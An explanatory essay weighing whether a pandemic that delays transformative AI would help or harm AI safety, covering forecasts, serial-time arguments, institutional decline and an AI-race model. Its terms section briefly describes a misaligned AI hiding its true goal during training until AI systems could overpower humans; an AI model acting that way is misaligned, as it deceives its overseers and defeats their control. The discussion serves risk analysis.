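# Whether a Mass-Mortality Pandemic That Delayed Transformative AI Would Help or Harm AI Safety

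## The question, and what kind of pandemic it concerns

AI safety is research on making artificial intelligence do what people intend and keeping it under their control. A major worry in the field is that AI may become very powerful before anyone knows how to make it safe. A pandemic that killed a large share of humanity would have many far worse effects than slowing AI development, but it would probably do that too. Writers on catastrophic risk disagree about whether the survivors would be safer from AI or in more danger from it.

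*Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?*, a short question that was posted on the forum LessWrong in the 2020s and drew no comments, poses the problem in a stark form. In its scenario, engineered diseases bring down civilisation within the decade, but enough people are immune for humanity to survive. Many states fall apart, and AI regresses for decades along with much else. Did the dark age narrowly avert a worse disaster, because the civilisation it destroyed was about to wipe itself out with AI? Or did it only delay that disaster by a century or so? The post also raises the worry that the survivors' descendants might get AI under control and still build a future that lacks much of what people now care about.

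### The terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The AI transition is the period in which people build it and settle who controls it and for what purposes.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers, or humanity, intend. It is hard because developers train a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher, and the score is only a stand-in for what they want. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the model could still navigate, but it kept heading right. It had learned to go right, which during training looked the same as learning to get the coin.

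A wrong goal does no harm in a game, but a much more capable system with a wrong goal would have reason to perform well in training and hide that goal until AI systems were together strong enough to defeat any human response. An AI takeover is when misaligned systems take lasting control from humans.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what the future could hold. As Shulman and Thornley point out, a catastrophe from which humanity ever recovers does not qualify, even if the recovery takes many millennia. An AI takeover would normally qualify, but a pandemic that killed billions might not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the chance that people survive differs from the chance that they rebuild.

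Nick Beckstead makes a related point in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), a post for the charity evaluator GiveWell. The formal definition of existential risk leaves open whether an event that kills hundreds of millions of people counts as one, since that depends on what happens in the long run. The AI transition is a large part of what happens after such an event.

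### Three sizes of pandemic

A severe pandemic here means one that kills about 5% of humanity while states and industry keep working. In a world of roughly 8.3 billion people, that is about 400 million deaths. The benchmark is the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, or 3–5% of the world's population, according to GiveWell. Each world war killed a comparable or slightly smaller share. So industrial society has survived shocks of almost this size, but only a few.

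An extreme pandemic kills about 30% of the world's population, or some 2.5 billion people today. That is on the scale of the Black Death in Europe, which killed an estimated 30% to 60% of the population between 1346 and 1350. Medieval figures are rough, and estimates of the share killed worldwide range from 17% to 45%. No industrial society has been through a pandemic this deadly. Beckstead emphasizes that the Black Death struck before the rapid progress of recent centuries began, so its aftermath is weak evidence about whether such progress would continue after a similar pandemic.

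A collapse is a pandemic and aftermath that kill at least 90% of people and end industrial society for a time. At 90%, around 800 million people would be left, about the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. There is no good historical comparison. The usual one is the arrival of smallpox in the Americas, but those deaths were regional, occurred over generations, and were partly caused by conquest. It may also be a poor guide to the future. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports an argument from one team of forecasters that the worst historical epidemics often struck populations with no immunity to a disease already common elsewhere. In a connected world, mass death on that scale would require a new pathogen.

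Collapses also differ in how long they last. *On Collapse Risk (C-Risk)* distinguishes a dark age from a "bounce", in which survivors restore a substantial core of modern technology within one generation.

The pandemic's size matters because the delay to AI may not grow in proportion to the damage. Most of the chip factories, AI companies and safety researchers would survive a severe pandemic. AI might be delayed briefly or not at all, and the pandemic would affect it mainly through politics. A collapse would cause a long delay, but few of the people now working on alignment would be alive to use it. A different society would then try again to build transformative AI, possibly without today's research. The effects of an extreme pandemic are the hardest to predict, since it could delay AI for years while leaving the same rival governments in place, poorer and more frightened. Someone could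 consistently believe that a severe pandemic would make AI more dangerous and a collapse would make it less dangerous, or the reverse.

### How likely such a pandemic is

The oldest figures still cited come from a conference in Oxford in July 2008, where participants gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median guess of 60% that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people in that period. Covid-19 passed that death toll in 2020. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution.

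Newer estimates come from more careful exercises. In the 2022 tournament that Williams describes, 89 superforecasters (people with strong records on short-range questions) and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Shulman and Thornley use 2025 predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its users gave a 33% chance that the human population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 23% chance that, if that happened, an engineered pathogen would be the cause. Multiplying the two gives a 7.6% chance of such a fall caused by an engineered pathogen.

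| Forecasters | Deaths, by 2100 | Natural pathogen | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | at least 1 billion | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Williams) | over 1% of humanity | 3.6% | 4% |
| Biorisk experts, 2022 (Williams) | over 1% of humanity | 8.1% | 10.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Williams) | at least 10% of humanity | 1% | 0.8% |
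| Biorisk experts, 2022 (Williams) | at least 10% of humanity | 0.85% | 3% |
| Metaculus users, 2025 (Shulman and Thornley) | at least 10% of humanity | no figure | 7.6% |

None of these thresholds matches the three pandemic sizes, but they bracket them. For engineered pathogens, the chance of a pandemic at least as bad as the severe one is between 0.8% and 4% on the superforecasters' numbers and between 3% and 10% on the experts'. An extreme pandemic must be less likely than those in the 10% rows. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) gives a rough indication of the chance of collapse. Its users give a 7% chance that a global biological catastrophe, if one occurs, cuts the population by 95% or more. Multiplying this by the 7.6% gives a chance of about 0.5% by 2100.

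The forecasters disagree most about extinction. The experts put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, a third of their figure for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters put it at 0.01%, about an eightieth of their own figure for such a catastrophe.

All of these forecasts run to 2100, but the question concerns only a pandemic that arrives before transformative AI. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 7.6% is about 1% per decade. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, looked at the next ten years and gave a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people in a single year, and a 2.2% chance that biological weapons would. But a severe pandemic would kill about 400 times as many people, and the forecasters reasoned from cases like Covid-19 and the influenza of 1957–58.

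An even spread is probably wrong, because AI itself may raise the risk in the years before the transition. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, whose median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% assuming that language models gain several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the specialists expected model safeguards combined with screening of synthetic DNA orders to bring the risk back close to 0.3%.

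*We don't know how concerned experts are* argues that these estimates deserve very little weight. Only 3% of the about 1,500 specialists invited to the language-model study took part, and the 2022 tournament recruited many of its experts through organisations already worried about existential risk. The 10% and extinction figures come from the tournament's final survey, which only seven biorisk experts answered. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* criticises another much-quoted number, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, as poorly supported.

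These objections seem right about the numbers. They still leave the question open, because the odds of a pandemic determine how much the question matters in practice but not what would follow if one occurred.

### What counts as help or harm

Here, a pandemic helps AI safety if it lowers the chance that the AI transition ends in existential catastrophe, and harms it if it raises that chance. So a lot depends on how high the chance is to begin with, and there is no agreement on that. Ord estimates 10% over a century, based on a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists other estimates: Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, calls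 such numbers wild guesses.

If an AI catastrophe is 99.99% likely, nearly any change of circumstances looks worthwhile, because the odds can hardly get worse. If it is 1% likely, a delay could lower the risk by at most one percentage point, while a worse-run world could raise it by many.

The measure also covers which people control AI if it does stay under human control. A narrow group of rulers could use it to make their power or their values permanent, an outcome called lock-in. This risk exists even without a pandemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts considering a future of rapid AI progress gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two today. A harsh government that came to power after a pandemic might make an AI takeover less likely but lock-in more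 likely by stopping an AI race, in which competitors cut back on safety to be first.

The deaths from a pandemic should be counted separately from its effect on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why such catastrophes are bad: they could kill billions of people, and they could end or permanently cripple civilisation. The effect on AI safety bears only on the second, long-run reason. Even a clear finding that delay lowers AI risk would be no argument for a pandemic, because the delay would not undo the deaths and governments can slow AI without killing anyone.

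### The debate so far

Some people think a delay would help, because alignment research needs more time than the current pace of AI allows. Others think the pandemic would leave the world poorer, less trusting and perhaps more authoritarian, and that such a world would handle AI worse however much extra time it had. A third group thinks people would just face the same problem later, with about the same odds of solving it.

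The arguments are older than the LessWrong question, and most were first made in answer to other questions. In June 2013, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky suggested that slower growth might favour safety work, since that work depends more on insights that build on one another ("FAI" is friendly AI, an early name for aligned AI). Later that year, Brian Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* argued that catastrophes make war, and therefore a reckless AI race, more likely.

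In a 2015 post, Beckstead replied to people who believed that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction with its long-run prospects largely unchanged. He thought recovery was likely but not certain, and worried that a recovered world might have worse culture and institutions. Since 2025, the discussion has turned to a related case, in which civilisation collapses after building advanced AI and has to face the alignment problem again.

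The literature on this question remains small. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* says that very little work on the aftermath of such catastrophes considers anything beyond the probability of eventual recovery, and the AI transition would come after that recovery.

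## The case that a delay would help

Alignment research may need more years than remain before transformative AI arrives, and hiring more researchers may not speed it up much. If so, an event that delayed AI could let the research finish in time, however terrible the event was in other ways. A separate argument is that a society that spent decades rebuilding its industry might be wiser by the time it could build advanced AI.

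### Safety work as a chain of insights

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the question about economic growth rather than disasters. He had grown up thinking growth was plainly good, and he still thought it would be if technology kept improving at a steady pace. But he expected the future to depend on whether people learned to build safe AI before someone built unsafe AI, and he suspected that faster economic growth made unsafe AI more likely to come first.

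Yudkowsky thought extra money and people would speed up work on unsafe AI more than work on safe AI. Safe AI, in his view, required a theory of how a system could keep rewriting itself without losing its original goals, and perhaps also a way to give it the right goals in the first place. Each idea in such a theory builds on earlier ones, so the work takes serial time, meaning calendar time that more people cannot replace. Unsafe AI could instead come from many teams each contributing a piece, with a lot of computing power to make up for what nobody understood. A richer world has more teams and more computers, so it would reach unsafe AI sooner. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer a deadline in 2055 to one in 2035.

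He anticipated the objection that a richer world would also fund more safety research and educate more geniuses. He answered that the same wealth would pay for more AI research in general, and that most of this research pushed towards unsafe AI.

Yudkowsky was comparing economic growth of 4% a year with growth of 1%. He did not propose slowing the economy on purpose, which he thought would be risky and ineffectual, and he remarked in the discussion that war seemed different in kind from poverty. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would resemble a war more than a decade of slow growth, so his argument covers only the delay it would cause and not its effects on the survivors.

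### A worked example

Suppose safety needs 20 years of serial work and dangerous capability will arrive in 15. Without a setback, the safety work finishes five years too late. The table shows what happens if a pandemic slows safety work, capabilities work, or both from the start.

| What the pandemic does | Capability arrives | Safety is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 15 | Year 20 | Safety 5 years late |
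| Halves the pace of capability work only | Year 30 | Year 20 | Safety 10 years early |
| Halves the pace of both | Year 30 | Year 40 | Safety 10 years late |
| Halves the pace of capability work, cuts the pace of safety work by a third | Year 30 | Year 30 | A tie |

If a delay multiplies the 15 years needed for capability by *c* and the 20 years needed for safety by *s*, safety comes first only when 15*c* is greater than 20*s*, which means *c* must be more than a third larger than *s*. A long delay that stretches both timelines equally does not help, and it increases the number of years by which safety is late.

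A pandemic might also stop capability work for a while. The benefit would then depend on how much safety work continued during the stoppage. A five-year stoppage would close the five-year gap if safety researchers kept working at full pace. At a quarter of that pace, closing the gap would take a 20-year stoppage, and if safety work stopped too, the gap would not close.

The third row of the table gives an objection from mwengler, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post. If a slowdown doesn't change the ratio of safe to unsafe AI work, people still reach unsafe AI first, only later. An example that Wei Dai offered in the same thread to support Yudkowsky illustrates this problem too. Dai supposed that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and that each year the world does 10 units of work on unsafe AI and one on safe AI. With no growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both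 kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35.

In Dai's model, safety work reaches 100 units by the deadline whether growth is fast or slow, which is a twentieth of what it needs. Dai's case for slower growth is that it gives the world 65 more years in which something could change the ratio.

Yudkowsky suggested that this something was the movement of people worried about AI, which he said was growing faster than the economy. Another commenter, owencb, thought this was the best argument that growth might be harmful, but pointed out that it depends on how much a slower economy would also slow the movement's growth. He guessed that the movement's growth would slow somewhat, but proportionally less than the economy's. That guess is harder to defend for a pandemic, which could kill or scatter a small community of researchers and end its funding.

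Growth is also a poor guide to how fast AI advances. Kawoomba, another commenter, observed that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything could outweigh the effect of growth on it. For example, a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed. After a pandemic, governments could spend a larger share of a smaller economy on AI, which would then be delayed less than the fall in output suggests.

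### Whether the effect is tiny, or runs the other way

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the most detailed attack on the argument, also in the thread. He said it needed five things to be true together:

- Whether people build safe or unsafe AI matters more for the future than anything else.
- This will happen soon, and relevant work is already under way.
- The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
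- The main difficulty in finding that theory is serial depth.
- One per cent more economic activity this year noticeably changes how much AI work happens in parallel.

Christiano thought none of these was more likely than not to be true, and he put the chance that all five were true at less than 1%. Even if they were, he thought the effect would be tiny. He roughly estimated that a 1% rise in productivity makes the future 0.00002% worse, and he guessed that the benefit from a lower risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger.

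Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough steps on the way to it. A sceptic could have done this to the moon landing by including steps that turned out to be unnecessary and leaving out alternative routes. Yudkowsky put the odds at between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favour of the first claim and considered the second irrelevant. He thought the third and fourth were one claim that Christiano had split in two, and gave them combined odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. He gave the last claim odds of at least 10 to 1. Multiplied together, these odds give a probability of roughly 50% to 66%, compared with Christiano's 1%. But Yudkowsky conceded that growth might have enough other good effects to reverse his conclusion.

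Christiano's argument that the effect is tiny is much weaker here, because he was discussing a 1% change and a pandemic that killed 5% or 30% of humanity would be a far larger shock. His comparison with war matters more for the same reason. If the danger from conflict outweighs the benefit of slower AI when growth dips slightly, it could easily do so after a catastrophe.

He also thought growth was good in general because it speeds up what people are trying to do, such as educating children and improving government, more than it speeds up wars, accidents and ageing. A delayed world therefore goes through more wars and other dangers before it reaches any given technology. At the rate of about 1% per decade implied by the Metaculus forecasts, a 30-year delay would add roughly a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of the survivors.

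The researcher Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions but drew the opposite conclusion. She argued that growth makes research less parallel. If the population stays about the same, growth lets each person get more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people, each starting out ignorant. Robotic cars, for instance, would give a safety researcher back the hours now spent in traffic. So if safety work suits a few people thinking for a long time, a richer economy should favour it. Christiano found this persuasive. He said Yudkowsky would be right only if a lack of calendar years hurt such work several times more than dividing it among many people did.

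Grace assumed a roughly steady population, but a pandemic would shrink it. If the survivors stayed as productive as before, total output would fall, but each researcher would still do as much in a lifetime. With fewer people working side by side, her reasoning implies that parallel work would suffer more than serial work, which is what Yudkowsky wanted. But if the survivors had to spend their days finding food, or lacked reliable electricity, each would complete less serial work and AI safety would be worse off. A severe pandemic might resemble the first case, and a collapse would certainly resemble the second. Neither case accounts for researchers who die partway through work that nobody else fully understands.

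### The serial-time argument in 2026

Nate Soares, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, restated the argument in 2022 with a toy model. In it, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AI with human-level abilities is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if all 900 parallel person-years get done in exchange.

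Soares had in mind AI researchers who justified their work by saying it also advanced alignment, but the model applies equally to a delay. If AI were 20 years away, five more years would be enough, provided that work on all four problems continued without interruption. That condition would be hard to meet. If each problem depended on one person's unwritten understanding, a pandemic that killed 30% of people at random would leave all four of those people alive only about a quarter of the time.

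To explain why some problems would take so long, Soares pointed to the history of mathematics and physics, where researchers often build a field around slightly wrong concepts. These last until a younger generation has enough training to see what is wrong and a fresh enough view to replace it. If alignment needs several rounds of this, no crash programme can finish it in five years.

The premise that alignment research is serial fits some of the work better than the rest. Soares's rule of thumb was that work close to observing existing systems is easier to divide up, while work that needs a new theory is more serial. In 2013 there were no powerful systems to observe, and Yudkowsky was thinking almost entirely about theory. Much of the research in 2026 consists of experiments on trained models, such as testing how they behave, examining their internal workings, and building monitors for them.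 More people and more computers speed up this work. It also needs capable models to study, so a delay that stopped new models from appearing would hold back some safety research too, although the existing models could keep researchers busy for years. The serial premise still fits the theoretical work, but it is unclear how much theoretical work alignment will need.

Yudkowsky's other premise, that capability research is easy to do in parallel, also looks weaker than it did. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, examines what happens when AI systems take over research and the number of researchers explodes. Trammell explains that two teams that make the same discovery are hardly better than one, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work usefully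 and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Training an AI model likewise includes long sequences of computations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening any single experiment requires something like faster chips.

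If capability research also has steps that must be done in sequence, it differs less from safety research than Yudkowsky supposed, and a general slowdown gives safety less of an advantage. In 2013, the commenter jimrandomh had already suspected that progress in chips was more serial than safety research, since the chip industry had plenty of money and safety had very little. Another commenter, Vaniver, wondered whether people tend to see their own work as a chain of insights and other people's as something a larger team could finish sooner.

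Trammell gives reasons to doubt that automation will make early safety work pointless by letting a million AI researchers redo it in a month. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If alignment needs a new way of seeing the problem, a million similar minds might all miss it, and years of earlier human thought would still be valuable. However, AI agents can share notes and code without years of training, and Trammell expects them to bring a large one-time jump in how much research can run in parallel. He thinks developers may also learn to make them more varied than human teams. He says researchers have barely studied the important question of how much these limits would constrain AI research.

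A related argument concerns how competent a society is rather than serial time. *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?* asks whether a somewhat better-run society might be in more danger from AI. Better policies on housing, immigration and energy would bring more talented people together and make large experiments cheaper, which could speed up capabilities more than safety. The "valley" is the range in which a society is competent enough to build dangerous AI but not to control it. The essay calls this conclusion distasteful and the counterarguments underwhelming. By the same reasoning, a pandemic might leave a society too weak to build dangerous AI. But the society would have to cross the valley again as it recovered, so it would benefit only if it then crossed faster or more carefully.

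### A wiser society meets AI

In a 2015 post for GiveWell, Nick Beckstead reports another reason for hope, which he had heard in conversation. A catastrophe might set industry back further than science and society, so humanity would be more mature when it reached dangerous technologies such as advanced AI.

A delay could help even if no alignment researcher survived, because governments, public debate and scientific culture could have more time to mature. The gain in maturity is the number of years the pandemic sets industry back minus the number it sets society back. Suppose transformative AI is 20 years away when a pandemic strikes. If the pandemic sets industry back 40 years and society back 10, AI arrives in year 60, when society is as mature as it would otherwise have been in year 50. That is a gain of 30 years. But if the pandemic sets society back 50 years, society has only the maturity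 of year 10 when AI arrives, and is less prepared than it would have been without the pandemic.

Whether a delay would help therefore depends heavily on the size of the pandemic. A severe pandemic would set industry back only a little, so even modest damage to trust or government could outweigh the benefit of the delay. A collapse would delay AI much longer, but it could also destroy the institutions that are supposed to mature in that time.

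Beckstead did not think the argument outweighed the dangers on the other side, though he said this judgement would be hard to justify formally. This was partly because preparing for AI decades early is difficult. People do not yet know what work they will need or what others will leave undone, and much of the work gets easier as the technology approaches. He thought the character of the people and institutions in charge was more reliably important, and that a catastrophe was more likely to make it worse.

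In a comment under the post, Sören Mindermann replied that the people and institutions themselves could improve with extra time. He wrote that someone who believed social progress would otherwise come too late might even consider a catastrophe on this scale "the only path to a positive outcome". He called that belief debatable and did not say he held it. In the best case he could imagine, humanity would get a few hundred more years and make as much social progress as in the past few hundred, which he called fairly optimistic.

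Beckstead granted that institutions might have more time to improve. But he did not see why a catastrophe should slow technology more than social progress, since it might damage whatever has been driving both. He also thought civilisation was on course to be reasonably well prepared, so a major disruption could raise the risk more than lower it.

The two men disagreed partly about how likely the world is to fail with AI as things stand. The likelier failure is, the less a disruption could make things worse. But even if Mindermann's pessimist is right about the odds, he still has to show that a pandemic would improve them. Calling it "the only path" also assumes that governments and companies could never slow AI deliberately, which several 2026 proposals call for.

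The little evidence on whether institutions recover faster than industry is not encouraging. Another commenter on the GiveWell post, Colin Rust, recalled that by some measures world trade did not return to its level before the First World War until the 1990s. Technology had advanced far beyond its 1914 level long before then, so in this case cooperation between countries took longer to recover than technology did. This is only one example, and trade is only a small part of what people mean by maturity.

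### Whether disaster teaches caution

Survivors of a pandemic that killed billions might also take other global dangers more seriously and prepare for AI sooner.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Rob Bensinger thought a catastrophe might have this effect on a society's intellectual elites if it did not devastate them. He added that a catastrophe would probably favour strong and relatively undemocratic governments, and that AI risk is easier to explain to a few dictators than to millions of voters. He offered both points as counterarguments to his own view. He suspected that most catastrophes would do the opposite, because people find it easier to think far ahead when they do not feel immediately threatened.

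Beckstead doubted that people would apply the lesson to other dangers. People who want better defences against pandemics often cite the 1918 influenza, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He saw no clear reason why people would learn a broader lesson from a deadlier pandemic.

Mindermann objected that the 1918 influenza had not resulted from a failure of international coordination. He suggested that people might learn to cooperate on other problems after a catastrophe caused by such a failure. Beckstead answered that coordination failures had probably helped cause many devastating wars, which did not seem to have made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

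His answer is convincing but incomplete, because disasters can produce institutions with broad purposes. The two world wars, for example, led governments to found the League of Nations and the United Nations. It is less clear that such institutions would help with a technology their founders had not thought about.

Yudkowsky himself distrusted arguments of this type. When someone suggested that rapid change would make people more interested in keeping AI stable, he called the connection fragile and weak. He said the same of most arguments that events will change people's beliefs and thereby lead them to the right policy. It is too easy to argue the opposite. One commenter expected an economic slump to make people take more risks with technology to restore growth, and Yudkowsky replied that a slump could just as easily make them pessimistic about technology.

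The lesson would probably be more relevant to AI safety if people had engineered the pathogen, and most relevant if they had used AI to do it. Survivors would then have direct evidence that AI could help kill on a vast scale, and might restrict powerful models. But they would have learned to fear people misusing AI, so a government could respond by keeping the technology for itself, under tight security, and still build a system it could not control.

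## The case that a damaged world would handle AI worse

Extra time helps only if people use it well. Writers who expect a catastrophe to make AI more dangerous mostly accept that it would slow technology down. But they worry about who would be building AI once the work resumed, how threatened those people would feel by their rivals, and how much they would spend on safety.

### Less capable people in charge

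Nick Beckstead's main argument, in his 2015 post for GiveWell, is about what he calls irrevocable technological mistakes, such as creating a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). He thinks this mistake would be much more likely if less capable, less thoughtful scientists developed AI under an authoritarian regime in a violent world than if highly capable scientists developed it in open societies.

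Beckstead's account of how a pandemic could lead to that regime begins with scientific training. Much of what good researchers know is tacit, so students have to learn it from their teachers in person. Progress therefore needs enough experienced scientists, enough talented students, people who can turn results into technology, and institutions to support them. Only a few parts of the world have all of these. If a catastrophe hit those places hardest, science might stall for decades and open societies might lose power relative to authoritarian ones. People could still use existing weapons during the stall, because using an invention is easier than making a new one.

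The argument holds only if the pandemic kills unevenly or damages institutions out of proportion to the death toll. A pandemic that killed 30% of people at random would leave the same proportion of careful scientists among the survivors, and much the same balance between democracies and dictatorships.

Beckstead doesn't claim to know this would happen, and a large part of his case is how little anyone knows. The scientific and social progress of the last few centuries has no parallel, and the historians he consulted disagreed about its causes. David Christian thought something like industrialisation was almost inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations. Joel Mokyr thought it had required an unusual scientific culture in Europe, which valued experiments and questioned authority, and that without that culture no country would have developed digital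 computers.

Beckstead compares humanity to someone looking after a sapling and hoping it will become a great redwood. The owner has very little experience with saplings and doesn't understand how they work. If the sapling loses 40% of its branches, or goes without water for 20% longer than ever before, it may survive, but the owner can't be confident that it will grow as tall.

The analogy is a good reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the change would be for the worse. Beckstead's argument for that also assumes that present conditions are unusually good. He thinks that, by historical standards, the world has many capable people who care about human welfare, and its geopolitics are fairly favourable. If so, a major disruption would probably leave conditions worse, which is partly why he judged harm more likely than benefit.

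However, the developers who would build AI after a pandemic should be compared with those who would otherwise have built it, who may be less careful than the general state of the world suggests. If today's developers are already cutting corners in a race, a change in who builds AI would do less harm to safety.

People too incompetent to make AI safe would probably also be too incompetent to build it. A country whose science had decayed would struggle to make advanced chips, and by the time it could, its scientists might be as good as today's. But survivors could still build AI without being able to make it safe if they inherited chips, trained models and published methods that they could use without understanding them well.

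Capable scientists can also work for reckless governments. Beckstead notes that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War. That makes the loss of talent a weaker part of his argument than authoritarian rule and international violence.

### From dislocation to an AI race

In a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik argued that a catastrophe would disrupt societies and make war more likely, and that war or the fear of it would push countries such as the United States and China into an AI race. He expected governments to build the first human-level AI, or at least to control it, because he doubted that any military would leave such a powerful technology alone.

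Tomasik's evidence comes from nuclear weapons. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War, in a project that employed over 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China followed during the Cold War. India's programme grew out of its conflict with China, Pakistan's out of its 1971 war with India, and Israel's out of its wars with its neighbours. He thinks war brings public money and faster development, makes leaders willing to take risks to be first, and makes cooperation harder.

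If this is right, conflict would also shorten the delay that is supposed to make a pandemic helpful. Tomasik thought a new cold war would speed up AI. If a pandemic set AI back by ten years and the rivalry that followed brought it forward by eight, the world would have gained two years but become much more hostile.

But the nuclear cases support only the last step of the argument, that conflict leads to a race, because in each case the conflict came before the weapons programme. Tomasik offers little more than his judgement that it seems likely to support the claim that a catastrophe would lead to war, and he says that someone should study which catastrophes would do so. A pandemic is not an obvious candidate, because it would weaken every army at once and might give survivors no enemy to fight, unless they blamed a particular government for creating the pathogen.

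In the comments on Beckstead's post, Colin Rust observed that crises tend to cluster. He suggested that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. His example supports the idea that disasters are connected, but in it a war worsened a pandemic, while Tomasik's argument depends on a pandemic causing a war.

Tomasik also lists ways catastrophes might help. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, researchers got two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp to cooperate by giving them problems they could solve only together. Pandemics threaten everyone, so preventing them might similarly bring countries together, and the institutions those countries built might later help with AI. Tomasik calls this idea extremely speculative. Countries that had worked together to stop a disease could still compete over AI because it promised military dominance.

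He grants that a war can lead to something like the United Nations, but thinks wars usually lead to more wars. He is less sure about the value of extra time. A poorer world might have longer to reflect on AI, but a richer one has more people free to do so and less social hostility.

In a note added in 2015, Tomasik withdrew his support for work to prevent catastrophes other than those from AI. He prioritises reducing suffering, and he had come to think that some catastrophes had a real chance of ending humanity, which would prevent the suffering that space colonisation might spread. He did not withdraw the claim that catastrophes lead to conflict. He insisted that nobody should support a catastrophe, even if its long-run effects turned out to be good.

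### How hostility lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

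A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *μ*. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

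*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or when *s* is 1, if the formula gives a larger number.

With two teams and *μ* and *e* both at 0.5, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.02. Winning is worth 0.25, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so the team has no reason to cut its safety.

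If enmity rises to 1, the same cut gains the team 0.01 and still loses it 0.005, so both teams keep cutting until safety has fallen to 0.25. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%, though the technology and the teams' abilities have not changed.

| Enmity | Safety with two teams | Chance of disaster | Safety with four teams | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |
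| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.125 | 87.5% |

If a pandemic left only two of four teams able to compete, enmity could double without making a disaster more likely. The delay could also help by raising *μ*, which measures how much skill matters in the race compared with skipping precautions. If alignment researchers used the extra years to find precautions that slow teams down less, and *μ* doubled as a result, that too would offset a doubling of enmity.

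The result also depends on whether the teams know each other's capabilities. If they all do, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8. If a pandemic hit the leading country hardest and halved its lead, safety would fall to 0.4 even with no rise in enmity. Safety would rise if the pandemic hit the runner-up hardest.

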